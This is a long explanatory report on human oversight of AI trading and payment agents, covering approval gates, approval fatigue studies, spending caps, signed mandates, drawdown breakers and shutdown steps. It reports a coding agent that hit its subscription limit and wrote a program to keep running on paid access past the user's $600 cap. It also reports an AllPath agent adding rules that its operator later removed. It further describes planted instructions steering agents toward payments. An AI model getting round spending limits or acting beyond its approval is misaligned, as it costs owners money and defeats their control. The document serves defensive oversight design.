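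The operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide, ranging from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours, the longest being over a weekend. Such delays matter little for a long-term plan but can spoil a trade. The agent wrote in its notes that some orders waited 20 to 120 minutes for approval, by which time the price had moved. One rule was meant to sell Micron shares above $1,050, but the sale went through at $1,038.

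#### Five weeks without it

From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, 56 changes from the nightly review took effect without approval, usually within two minutes. Of these, 32 affected the paper account and 24 affected a "shadow" account, which copies the operator's real holdings but never sends orders.

The code checks rejected none of the 56 proposals. They test only whether a proposal starts from the current version of the file, has a higher version number and leaves the frozen fields unchanged, so a terrible trading rule can pass.

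The agent added 19 rules in this period. The operator removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. In the largest case, the agent added an option-selling rule to four strategies on 31 August, and the operator removed it from all four on 8 September. The operator never reversed any of the agent's edits to the conditions of existing rules.

On a live account, a bad rule could have traded with real money throughout those eight days. Prior approval might have prevented this, but it is hard to say for how many of the 11 rules. Zhang points out that the operator may have removed a rule for other reasons, such as to reorganise a strategy. A rule's flaws may also have become clear only after it had run for a few days.

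The operator's other decisions suggest that requiring approval would not have stopped them all. Changes proposed through the chat window still needed approval during the same five weeks, and the operator approved 53 and rejected one. Many of these changes probably came from the operator's own requests, so the high approval rate is not surprising.

#### What every check missed

The most worrying failure involved four strategies still marked as drafts. The program did not monitor drafts, so their stop-losses were off for days, while every page showed them as normal. If prices had fallen sharply, nothing would have sold the shares. The operator eventually noticed, and AllPath now labels such strategies "not monitored" wherever they appear.

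Another page showed the time the program submitted an order as if it were the time of the trade. The operator believed an order had gone through on Monday at 16:27, but it filled on Tuesday at 9:34.

In a third case, the broker's system reported success but supplied no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted although they did not exist. This used up five single-use rules, so they would not have retried the orders. The operator found the problem by reading the journal.

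In these cases, an approver could have understood every rule and still been wrong about what the system was doing. She therefore needs to see the program's current state as well as the text she is approving. For example, "Stop-loss at $170, last checked four minutes ago" is more useful than "Stop-loss at $170".

AllPath's documentation gives the example of an old request to buy $2,000 of AMD shares, prepared under a rule to buy when the price fell below $155. The approval card shows that the price was $154.62 at the time and is now $164.15, 6.2% higher. Someone who saw only the original request might approve a purchase that the rule no longer supports.

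Old proposals can also overwrite newer decisions. During development, a reviewer found that approving an outdated proposal could have cancelled a stricter stop-loss already in force. AllPath now refuses a proposal if the file has changed by even one character since the agent read it. Links for approving changes from a phone work only once and expire after 24 hours.

#### How far the AllPath results reach

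AllPath had one operator, who was also an author of the study and chose which incidents to describe. The operator explained the two rejections from memory on 12 September, about two to three weeks afterwards. No real money was at risk, and someone facing real losses might review proposals more carefully or reject them out of nervousness.

The two periods also came one after the other, in different markets, so the study can't show which arrangement was safer. Six proposals are too few to estimate how often an approver would reject one, because two rejections out of six are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

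### How often people approve things they should refuse

Approval fatigue and automation bias can make approval unreliable. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention as people answer more prompts. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, and it can affect even a single decision. Asking for fewer approvals should reduce fatigue but may do little about automation bias.

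#### Figures from coding

The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks programmers for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that programmers approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless.

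In an experiment described in the same article, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each tester's coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in manual review looking bad. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a destroyed file would have done them no harm. An investor may check a request more carefully when it concerns her own savings.

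Programmers also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarises an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code, in which new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, so they seem to be replacing approval in advance with supervision while the agent works. That can suit programmers, who can often restore an earlier version of a file, but it suits trading less well because an account owner can't cancel an order once it has filled.

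Growing trust is one explanation for this change, but *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish the work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Some reports involved both problems.

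#### An experiment with everyday tasks

Most private investors are not programmers, so *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) may be a better guide to their behaviour. Yan asked 113 people who did not work in the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and spending. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. For example, it tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read recent bank transactions.

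In the group that had to approve every action, members approved 40% of the unrequested ones. That figure includes a harmless phone call to the airport, which 88% of them allowed. Excluding the call, they approved 32%.

A second group set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. For each kind, people could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was about to act. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions they had not requested.

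This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but fewer prompts did not lead to more careful decisions. The two approval rates are not directly comparable, because people who chose "never" did not see those prompts. But with automatic decisions included, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the first group. Yan's experiment does not show why. People may have felt protected because they had already set some rules, and both groups reported a strong sense of control.

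An owner who never wants an agent to withdraw money from her live account should remove that permission when she grants the agent access. If she chooses "ask me first" instead, she will have to decide later, when she may be busy and the agent may give a plausible reason for the withdrawal.

#### Few decisions and plenty of time

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested people under conditions closer to those of an authorisation gate. The 36 participants each worked through six programming tasks with an AI agent and could spend several minutes checking each result. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions had warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

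Participants fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. An approver's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether she has checked an agent properly.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A firm choosing an approver should therefore probably prefer someone who understands trading to someone who uses AI a lot.

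People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the study does not prove that five more minutes of checking would have helped everyone.

A good result on the supplied tests in this study can discourage people from looking further, as can a clean record in a simulated trial.

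### Whether sign-off is only a formality

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that human oversight can do harm by making a faulty system look safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concludes that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Agencies nevertheless point to the human overseer to justify using a questionable algorithm. When the algorithm causes harm, the blame can fall on the front-line worker who accepted its output instead of on the company that sold it or the officials who bought it.

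A company that sells trading agents could likewise release a poorly tested agent, add an Approve button and, after a loss, remind the customer that she clicked it. Her click would show that she had accepted the risk, even if nothing on the screen could have helped her find the fault.

A supporter of authorisation gates can reply that approvers rarely have to decide whether to open one, while many overseers face a constant stream of cases. Green himself told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green*). An investor who opens a gate once or twice a year can spend a whole evening on the evidence.

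Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, makes a similar argument by comparing a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The reviewer in the second system may be too tired to notice the one dangerous request, even though reviewing more actions sounds safer. In Turan's simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw 64% of actions. However, Turan assumed that the reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then became steadily less reliable, and the simulation doesn't show whether real reviewers behave this way.

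Green's own proposal also resembles an authorisation gate, because in both the main decision comes before the system goes into use. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it, including with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then to submit the justification for public review and approval. But a private investor has no public body to review her reasoning, and she may already have spent weeks building the agent she is supposed to judge.

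#### How far the evidence supports the reply

The experiments support the claim that too many prompts make people less careful. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands about three times as often early in a session as after 50 prompts. People also seem to treat larger decisions differently, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Some of those rejections may occur because users prefer another approach, as in AllPath, rather than because they found an error. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

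There is much less evidence that people decide well when they face only a few decisions. The testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue could explain much. The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues made only 12 decisions each and still approved a quarter of the bad requests on the best screen. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues had just six tasks and missed most of the hidden mistakes.

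None of these experiments tested an authorisation gate itself, where a customer reviews months of records before deciding whether to risk her own money. She has more time than the participants did and a stronger reason to be careful, so she would probably do better, but nobody has measured by how much. Until someone does, a seller should not treat a customer's approval as proof that an agent is safe.

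#### Making the decision less of a formality

An approver can make it easier to refuse live access by writing down her conditions before she sees the trial results. For example, she might decide that a single order in the wrong account means another month of simulation. Without a written condition, she may be tempted to explain away such an error after a long and mostly successful trial.

The approver should also check some of the evidence herself. She could compare 20 randomly chosen orders from the broker's records with her instructions, and run one test that isn't in the summary. This might take an hour. If 10% of the orders were wrong, a sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one wrong order. If 1% were wrong, the chance would be only about 18%, so a spot check can't replace a full count of errors.

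A second approver helps most if she decides before hearing the first one's opinion. Suppose each approver has a 24% chance of accepting a bad request, as in the best case of Hossain and colleagues' experiment. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept it only about 6% of the time. With the short description, which fooled people 55% of the time, both would accept it about 30% of the time. The real figures would be higher, because a well-hidden fault is likely to fool both people.

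Firms can also test their approvers by occasionally sending a request with a planted fault, such as a trial log that contains a repeated order. Approving it must not open the real gate. The test would show whether approvers read the log, and it might also make them more alert for a while. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest the effect of a warning wears off quickly.

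To deal with Green's concern about blame, the owner or firm should add to its record of the gate's opening the request exactly as the approver saw it and the name of whoever prepared it. If the agent later loses money because of a fault that the seller knew about but left out of the request, the record will show that the approver had no chance to consider it.

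## Limits, transaction approvals and shutdown after live access is granted

After an approver grants an agent live access, the agent may place hundreds of orders before anyone looks at it again. Preset limits provide most of the protection during that time, so the approver should choose them when she grants access.

### Robinhood's ring-fenced account

The simplest limit is a separate account with little money in it. About 200,000 Robinhood customers had opened one for an agent by November, according to the comparison site Finder.

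The agent can trade only in that account, but according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, it can read the account numbers, holdings, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. A planted instruction could therefore make an agent with $300 to spend reveal details of $300,000 in savings in her other accounts, which a thief could use to pose convincingly as Robinhood staff. A customer who doesn't want an agent to see her savings may have to keep them at another firm.

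The rules on confirming trades depend on which kind of agent a Robinhood customer uses. For the agents built into the app, Robinhood shows the approval setting during setup and turns it on by default, and the customer can change it at any time. For outside agents such as Claude, Robinhood was still introducing its own approval setting in November, and Finder reports that not all customers had it. Without that setting, the agent asks before trading only if its instructions or the AI program's settings require it. Robinhood warns that an agent told to act without approval can place trades without confirmation.

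The agent also has a tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*. A separate tool places orders, so the agent may place an order without running the simulation first.

When Robinhood launched the accounts, it promised a notification for every trade, a live feed of the agent's activity and a button that disconnects the agent. These features help only if the customer is looking at her phone. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states that the company does not supervise, monitor or audit third-party agents, and that agentic trading may be hard to stop in real time. Robinhood's support team can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, but only after something has gone wrong.

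The account balance caps the loss only if the agent cannot borrow. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the built-in agent before its release, warns that customers with a margin account, which allows borrowing, can lose more than they put in. An owner who wants to cap losses at the balance should open the account without margin.

### Starting with a small live balance

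Some owners skip simulation and begin with a small amount of real money. Robinhood employees, for example, tested the built-in agent on real accounts that they funded themselves. Robinhood told them not to deposit more than they were prepared to lose, and warned them that the trade approval setting was unfinished and might not work.

The best argument for this approach is that it produces more realistic evidence. A small live order meets real fees, delays and rejections from the broker, and the agent cannot tell from a simulated balance that it is being tested. The approach can also be cheap, since at a broker that sells fractions of a share, 300 purchases of $1 each put at most $300 at risk. The owner can check every purchase against her instructions. She also finds out whether she reads the notifications, which is hard to learn when no real money is at stake.

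A small balance does not make it easier to tell whether the agent's returns come from skill or luck, because the formula for separating them depends on the length of the trading record in years, not the size of the account. It also leaves large orders untested. A $300 order cannot move the price of a heavily traded share, and a $300 account may be too small for many options trades, because a standard US share option covers 100 shares. Thieves also have little reason to attack an agent with $300, so a first month without incident doesn't show that it can resist them.

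Some tests are also unwise with real money. An owner who plants a false invoice to see whether her agent pays it should do so where no real payment can go out. If the agent pays it from a live account, she may lose the whole amount.

The most serious weakness is that depositing more money doesn't bring back the consent screen. A customer who authorised an agent to trade with $300 may add $10,000 after a good month without being asked to authorise it again, even though this is a bigger decision than connecting the agent was.

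An owner can reasonably skip a long simulation for an agent that only buys shares with its own small balance, provided they first test restarts and lost connections in paper trading. An agent that can borrow or send money should have a full simulated trial, because a single mistake can cost the entire balance or more.

### Why a cap on each order does not cap the loss

FinAgent limits each order to $25 by default, which sounds safe. But 1,000 orders at $25 move $25,000.

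Software can place a thousand orders quickly. Robinhood says the test version of its built-in agent could run automatic tasks as often as once a minute, and each run could place one or more trades. At one $25 order a minute, an agent would place $9,750 in orders during a normal US trading day of six and a half hours and reach its thousandth order on the third trading day.

How much of the $25,000 the owner loses depends on what the orders do. If the agent keeps buying and selling the same cryptocurrency, she mainly loses the fees, which come to $25 at 0.10% per order, or $575 at the 2.3% charged in DX Terminal Pro. If the orders are payments to a stranger, she loses the full $25,000.

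A ring-fenced account stops payments once the money runs out, but it does not stop repeated trading, since every sale provides cash for the next purchase. Robinhood customers' agents had traded more than $1.6 billion by November, according to Finder. That is over six times the $250 million their accounts held in late October.

The owner therefore also needs a cap on total spending over a day or month. For example, one of Robinhood's sample instructions tells the agent to buy $100 of a share every time the price falls 2% or more in a day. During a long decline, the agent could follow this instruction perfectly and spend the account's entire balance.

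#### Counting the money correctly

A cap on total spending can fail if two orders go out at almost the same time. Suppose the cap is $200 a day and the agent sends two $150 orders. If the software checks each one before it has recorded the other, both pass and the agent spends $300.

OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) solves the same problem for programs that pay to use an AI model. Before each request, the controller sets aside the most the request could cost. It then records the actual cost and returns the rest to the budget. If the software handled orders this way, it would reserve $150 for the first order, leaving $50, and reject the second. If the first order filled for $140, the software would return $10 to the budget. If the broker never answered, the $150 would stay reserved until someone found out what had happened.

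The owner should also check whether a "limit" stops spending or only sends a message. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which notifies the customer while programs keep running, from a hard limit, which blocks further requests.

Automatic top-ups can stop a small balance from limiting what an AI system spends. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, describes how a coding agent used up his subscription and then wrote a program to continue on paid access. It spent about $453 in one day, while three automatic card charges totalling $329.25 refilled the balance. The month's bill was $812.47, although he had set a $600 spending limit and a $600 cap on top-ups. This is one user's report, and it concerns payments for AI use, not trades. But a trading account that refills itself from a bank account has the same weakness, so only a person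 should be able to add money.

### A ladder of rising limits

An owner can raise the limits in steps as the agent builds up a record. She can choose the limits by deciding how much she is willing to lose to errors in an average month.

By the rule of three, n correct orders and no errors suggest an error rate below about 3/n. If the agent places m orders a month, each worth at most c dollars, and an error loses a fraction f of the order, then:

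expected monthly loss from errors ≤ (3/n) × m × f × c

Suppose the agent places 100 orders a month, an error costs a tenth of the order's value, and the owner accepts an expected loss of $10 a month. After n correct orders, she can allow orders of up to n/3 dollars. The limit is therefore $10 after 30 correct orders, $50 after 150, and $200 after 600.

The table applies these figures to a hypothetical agent that trades shares in large companies without borrowing. The agent has already passed a simulated trial, but the count starts from zero because live orders can fail in new ways.

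| Step | Money in the account | Cap per order | Cap on orders per day | Orders that need approval | Condition for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | $10 | $50 | All | 30 correct live orders, and a successful test of disconnecting the agent |
| 2 | $500 | $10 | $50 | Shares the agent has not bought before | 150 correct live orders in total, including after a restart and a rejected order |
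| 3 | $1,000 | $50 | $200 | Shares the agent has not bought before | 600 correct live orders in total, over at least six months |
| 4 | $2,000 | $200 | $400 | Shares the agent has not bought before | None; a higher limit needs a new approval request |

Profit is not a condition for any step, because six months of returns would say little about skill.

A person should approve each move up a step, but moves down should be automatic. After one wrong order, the agent goes back a step and the count of correct orders starts again. If the owner changes the agent to fix the fault, the agent goes back to step 1. If the balance grows beyond the amount for the step, as Lobstar Wilde's did, the owner should withdraw the excess.

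If errors come in clusters, the count of correct orders is weaker evidence, and the expected loss could be several times the $10 she planned for. An agent that sends money needs much lower caps, because a payment to the wrong person loses the whole amount (f = 1). With the other figures unchanged, 600 correct payments would justify a cap of $20.

### When a person should review a payment

Reviewing every payment wastes time and tires the reviewer. The owner can use four numbers to decide which payments are worth reviewing: the probability p that a payment is wrong, the probability d that a reviewer catches the error, the loss L if nobody catches it, and the cost C of the review and the delay.

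Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, she pays C, and errors still get through with probability 1 − d, so the expected cost is C + p × (1 − d) × L. Review is worthwhile when:

p × d × L > C

If 0.2% of payments are wrong, the reviewer catches half of the errors and a review costs $1, then review pays when the possible loss exceeds $1 ÷ (0.002 × 0.5), or $1,000. The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

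| Situation | Error probability | Chance of catching it | Cost | Review if the loss could exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine payment | 0.2% | 50% | $1 | $1,000 |
| Routine payment, tired reviewer | 0.2% | 5% | $1 | $10,000 |
| Routine payment, costly delay | 0.2% | 50% | $5 | $5,000 |
| First payment to a new recipient | 5% | 50% | $1 | $40 |

The 5% in the second row is roughly how often Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command late in a session. The error rate for new recipients is invented, but the real rate is probably higher than for existing ones, because planted instructions usually direct money to a new recipient. A rule based only on the amount would miss most of these payments.

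L is the possible loss, which may be much less than the transaction amount. A mistaken $1,000 payment to a stranger can lose the full amount. But if a mistaken share order typically loses 5% before the owner corrects it, the order would have to be worth $20,000 to put $1,000 at risk.

Delay can make review worse than no review for fast trades of any size. If the figures for routine payments apply, review saves an average of 0.1% of the possible loss, which is 0.005% of the value of a share order that could lose 5%. If the price moves against the owner by more than 0.005% on average while she decides, she loses more by reviewing than by trusting the agent. Fixed limits suit these trades better.

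The owner rarely knows p. She would need about 1,500 correct transactions to show that it is below 0.2%, so she should start with a low threshold and raise it later. She should also review any transaction that could cause a loss she couldn't afford, since an average treats one loss of $100,000 like 1,000 losses of $100. The threshold should apply to the running total for each recipient, or an attacker could request $900 several times.

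Amazon Web Services recommends a similar approach in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. It warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals", and advises companies to sort actions by risk. The sorting should follow fixed rules. If an AI model sorts the actions after reading the same material as the agent, an instruction planted in that material could cause it to label a theft as low-risk.

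Amazon's baseline puts all financial transactions in the higher-risk group. This makes sense for a company whose agents rarely make payments, but it would recreate the problem Amazon warns about if an agent makes hundreds of small purchases.

AWS allows a reviewer to approve a pattern of routine actions once, as a standing mandate. The approval should cover a specific action and resource, such as "buy up to $200 of Ford each month" rather than "buy shares", and the owner must be able to withdraw it. If a reviewer doesn't answer in time, the system should normally block the action.

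### Tying consent to one transaction

An approval protects the owner only if the agent cannot use it for something else. If she approves a $200 payment to her plumber, nobody should be able to change the amount to $2,000 or replace the plumber's account number.

European payment law deals with this through strong customer authentication. When a customer in the UK or EU starts an electronic payment, her bank generally has to check at least two of three things: something she knows (such as a PIN), something she has (such as a phone) and something that is part of her body (such as a fingerprint). *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, calls these knowledge, possession and inherence.

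For online payments, the rules also require "dynamic linking". The bank shows the customer the amount and the payee, and her approval produces a code that is valid only for that combination. Banks can skip the check for online payments of up to €30, but only until the customer has made five payments in a row without it or spent €100 in total on such payments, depending on which limit the bank uses.

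Agents don't fit these rules well. An agent has no fingerprint. If the customer gives it her PIN and access to the codes on her phone, one program controls both elements and the check proves little. She may also want the agent to buy something while she is asleep, from a shop and at a price she doesn't know in advance. Freshfields notes that none of the current rules explicitly provides for authentication by anything other than a person. If an agent makes many payments within seconds, a bank's software may also flag them as fraud.

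Freshfields describes a limited token as one solution. The customer completes the normal check once, and the agent receives a token that proves she did so but works only for a certain time and purpose. For example, a token might allow €100 of groceries from one shop this week. The wider the token's scope, the more useful it is to the agent and to anyone who tricks the agent, and the less the bank can infer about any particular payment from the customer's original approval.

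#### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, records the customer's consent in digitally signed documents called mandates. A secret key, normally kept on the customer's device, produces the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, which becomes invalid if even one digit of the document changes.

In the original version, a customer who is present signs a cart mandate that lists the exact items and price. This resembles dynamic linking, since the signature does not cover any other purchase. If she will be away, she signs an intent mandate in advance that describes what she wants and sets conditions, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The agent can buy when a purchase meets those conditions. The bank and the card network receive a third document, the payment mandate, which records that an agent was involved and whether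 the customer was present.

Signed mandates would help banks settle disputes that they now find difficult. If a customer claims that she authorised $200 and the agent spent $2,000, the bank can check what she signed. Mandates help less when the agent misunderstands her and drafts the wrong one. She may sign it without reading carefully, as people in the approval experiments often did, and the bank would then have proof that she agreed to the mistake.

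An intent mandate also leaves room for interpretation. Given an instruction such as "a comfortable hotel near the station for under $200", software can check the price, but "comfortable" is undefined. Only conditions that software can check work as risk limits.

### How three services ask for approval

Robinhood, Sequence and OpenAI let customers approve an agent's payments one by one, but they differ in what the agent receives and whether customers can turn approvals off.

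| Service | What the customer approves | How the agent pays | Without individual approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood's card for agents | Each purchase, in the banking app | With the number of a separate virtual card | Allowed, with a compulsory monthly limit |
| Sequence | Each transfer, through a link | By sending a request that Sequence holds | Allowed, separately for each API key |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The items, total and card, with a face or fingerprint check | With a token issued after approval | Planned |

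Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* says the agent can see the virtual card's number, settings and past purchases, but nothing else in the customer's account. Trading agents get much broader access. If the customer turns off approvals, she must set a monthly limit. The limit caps total spending but not any single purchase, so an agent with a $500 limit could spend it all on the first day. She can delete the virtual card without affecting her main one.

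Sequence automates transfers between accounts. According to Schlacht's *Approving agent-initiated transfers*, Sequence holds an agent's transfer and sends the customer a link by text message and e-mail. The link shows the proposed action and the reason for it. If the customer doesn't respond within 24 hours, Sequence refuses the transfer. Sequence requires approval by default for new keys, and it logs who approved each transfer and when.

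The agent writes the reason that appears on Sequence's approval page. If the agent has mistaken a fake invoice for a real one, its reason for paying will still be convincing, so the customer should check the recipient through a separate source. Sequence also returns the approval link to the agent, which can show it in the chat. This is convenient, but it is risky if the agent also controls the customer's web browser.

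Sequence now also allows agents with read-only access to request transfers. The money still can't move without approval, but customers who chose "read-only" may not expect these requests.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for its personal assistants, called dots. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the customer reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The payment network issues a token only after the customer approves. The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, and neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card.

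Requiring the customer's approval before the agent gets a token is a strength, because an agent misled by a planted instruction has no token to use until then. How much damage it could do with the token afterwards depends on whether the network also restricts the token to the approved shop and amount. Customers keep their card's usual protection for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items.

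OpenAI first offered the Wallet to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). On 2 December it extended the dots themselves to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, according to *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that a dot can also work through other apps the customer connects, and that she chooses what it may do on its own. If she connects a shop that has her card on file, the Wallet's fingerprint check may not cover purchases there.

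Constantin reports that OpenAI expects customers eventually to let their agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. The Wallet would then offer standing mandates as well as transaction approvals, and customers would need to set those limits as carefully as they would for a trading agent.

### Stopping the agent

The law requires some trading firms to have a control that cancels all their orders at once, but a private investor has to put together her own from a rule for detecting losses, a way to cut off the agent, and a plan for any orders or positions it leaves open.

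#### Drawdown breakers

A drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its highest point, as a fraction of that point. A drawdown breaker reduces the agent's freedom when this fraction passes a set level. Suppose an account has peaked at $2,000 and its owner chooses three levels:

- At $1,800, a drawdown of 10%, the software halves the cap on each order.
- At $1,700, or 15%, the agent can sell but not buy.
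- At $1,600, or 20%, the software disconnects the agent and alerts the owner.

Gradual steps are better than a single cut-off because ordinary bad luck will often trigger the first step. An account whose yearly returns average zero with a standard deviation of 20% is almost certain to fall 10% below its peak within a year, and has about an even chance of falling 20% below it. A drawdown is therefore a reason to examine the agent's orders, but not proof of a fault.

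Deposits can keep a badly written breaker from detecting a loss. If the account falls from its peak of $2,000 to $1,700 and the owner adds $300, the balance returns to $2,000 and the breaker registers no drawdown. A withdrawal can also trigger the breaker when there has been no loss. The software should adjust the recorded peak after every deposit or withdrawal.

A breaker also can't guarantee a maximum loss. Share prices can drop sharply overnight, so the account may go straight from $1,850 to $1,500. After the breaker disconnects the agent, the shares the agent bought can keep falling. A breaker reacts to losses that have already happened, so it is a poor defence against a single large payment to the wrong person.

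#### What disconnecting leaves behind

Disconnecting an agent prevents new orders but may not affect earlier ones. In the terms for its employee test, Robinhood said that turning off the agent would not cancel or reverse any order the broker had already received. Customers are safer assuming the same unless their own broker promises otherwise.

The shares and debts the agent took on also remain after the owner cuts off its access. If the agent was watching prices so that it could sell a falling share, that monitoring stops. If it had bought shares but not yet the option to protect them, the owner is left with unprotected shares. If it had borrowed money, interest continues to accrue.

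She can prepare for this by placing stop-loss orders with the broker. These keep working after the agent is gone, although in a fast market the sale may go through at a lower price than she chose.

In an emergency, the owner should work in this order:

1. Disconnect the agent in the broker's own app or cancel its key there. Closing the AI program may leave scheduled tasks or copies of the agent running.
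2. Pause or delete any automatic tasks that the broker runs for the agent.
3. Cancel its open purchase orders but keep the stop-loss orders that protect existing shares. A "cancel all" button may remove both.
4. Check the broker's records for new orders. At firms such as B2Broker, a credential can keep working until it expires.
5. Decide what to do with each holding. Selling everything immediately is simple, but it can be expensive if the market is closed or few people are buying.

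For a payment agent, she should also delete the virtual card and call the bank about any payment that has not yet gone through.

She should rehearse this during the first step of the ladder. She can have the agent place an order to buy one share far below the market price, disconnect the agent, and check whether the order is still open. The test takes a few minutes and shows her where the buttons are.

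### Events that should close the gate again

Changing the model is the clearest reason to withdraw live access, because the approver's evidence is about the old model. Switching can be very easy. Roberts reported that customers of Robinhood's built-in agents can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Robinhood made one OpenAI model free until the end of 2026, so some customers may switch in January 2027 to avoid paying for it. After a switch, a cautious owner would turn trade approvals back on and start the new model at the first step of the ladder.

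The agent can also change while the model stays the same. The version that Robinhood's employees tested remembered past conversations and holdings, and Robinhood told them that this memory would influence its later actions. They could ask the agent to display the memory and correct it. An owner should check her agent's memory from time to time, since a mistaken note could affect every later order.

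Robinhood lets customers subscribe to outside data services for their agents, including one that tracks social media posts about shares. These services could help an agent notice news sooner, but they may also expose the agent to text that strangers wrote to manipulate it.

Brokers can also give agents new powers. In May, Robinhood's agents could trade only shares, but by November they could also trade options and crypto. An approver who judged an agent on its share trading has no evidence about how it handles options, which can expire worthless. She should block the new assets if the broker allows it, or at least test the agent on them separately.

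| Event | What the owner should do before the agent continues |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new version of the same one | Repeat the simulated trial and return to step 1 |
| New prompt, tool or data source | Repeat the tests that the change could affect, including planted instructions, and return to step 1 |
| New type of asset | Block it, or test it separately with its own limits |
| Wrong, repeated or unexplained order | Disconnect the agent, find the cause and restart the count of correct orders |
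| Drawdown breaker reaches its last level | Compare every recent order with her instructions |
| Possible leak of a credential | Cancel it and issue a new one; an unchanged agent needs no new trial |
| Owner will be unreachable for several days | Disconnect the agent, or let it only sell |
| Approval reaches its end date | Review the record and approve again, or leave the agent disconnected |

The end date prompts a review that can catch gradual changes no single event reveals. The owner should put the date in her own calendar and cancel the agent's key that day if she hasn't had time to review its access.

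## What regulators require and who bears the loss

No US or EU rule makes a private investor complete a manual step before her own agent trades with real money. Investment firms in the EU and the UK, however, must have a designated person authorise a trading algorithm before they use it. US brokers must approve the people and accounts that reach the market through them, but they don't have to approve the software a customer uses. Most of what regulators have published about AI agents is guidance, and a firm does not break a rule merely by ignoring it.

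After a loss, payment law and the customer's contract usually matter more to her than these rules. Under both, her authorising the agent's access may count as consent to what the agent did.

### The US market access rule

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which Knight Capital later broke. The rule applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system, or that give their customers access to one.

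The US Code of Federal Regulations (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers with market access to check orders before they reach the market. The checks must reject orders that would take a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use its trading systems. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

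The broker must also keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It can delegate some of the regulatory checks, but only to a customer that is a registered broker or dealer. A firm bound by the rule therefore can't leave these checks to a customer's agent or to the company that made the AI model.

The rule protects the customer much less than this list suggests, because its financial limits protect the broker. If a customer has $2,000 in cash and her agent buys $2,000 of Ford shares instead of $200, the broker has no reason to reject the order, since she can afford it and its size is ordinary. The duplicate check might catch two identical orders in the same second, but probably not a second "monthly" purchase a week after the first.

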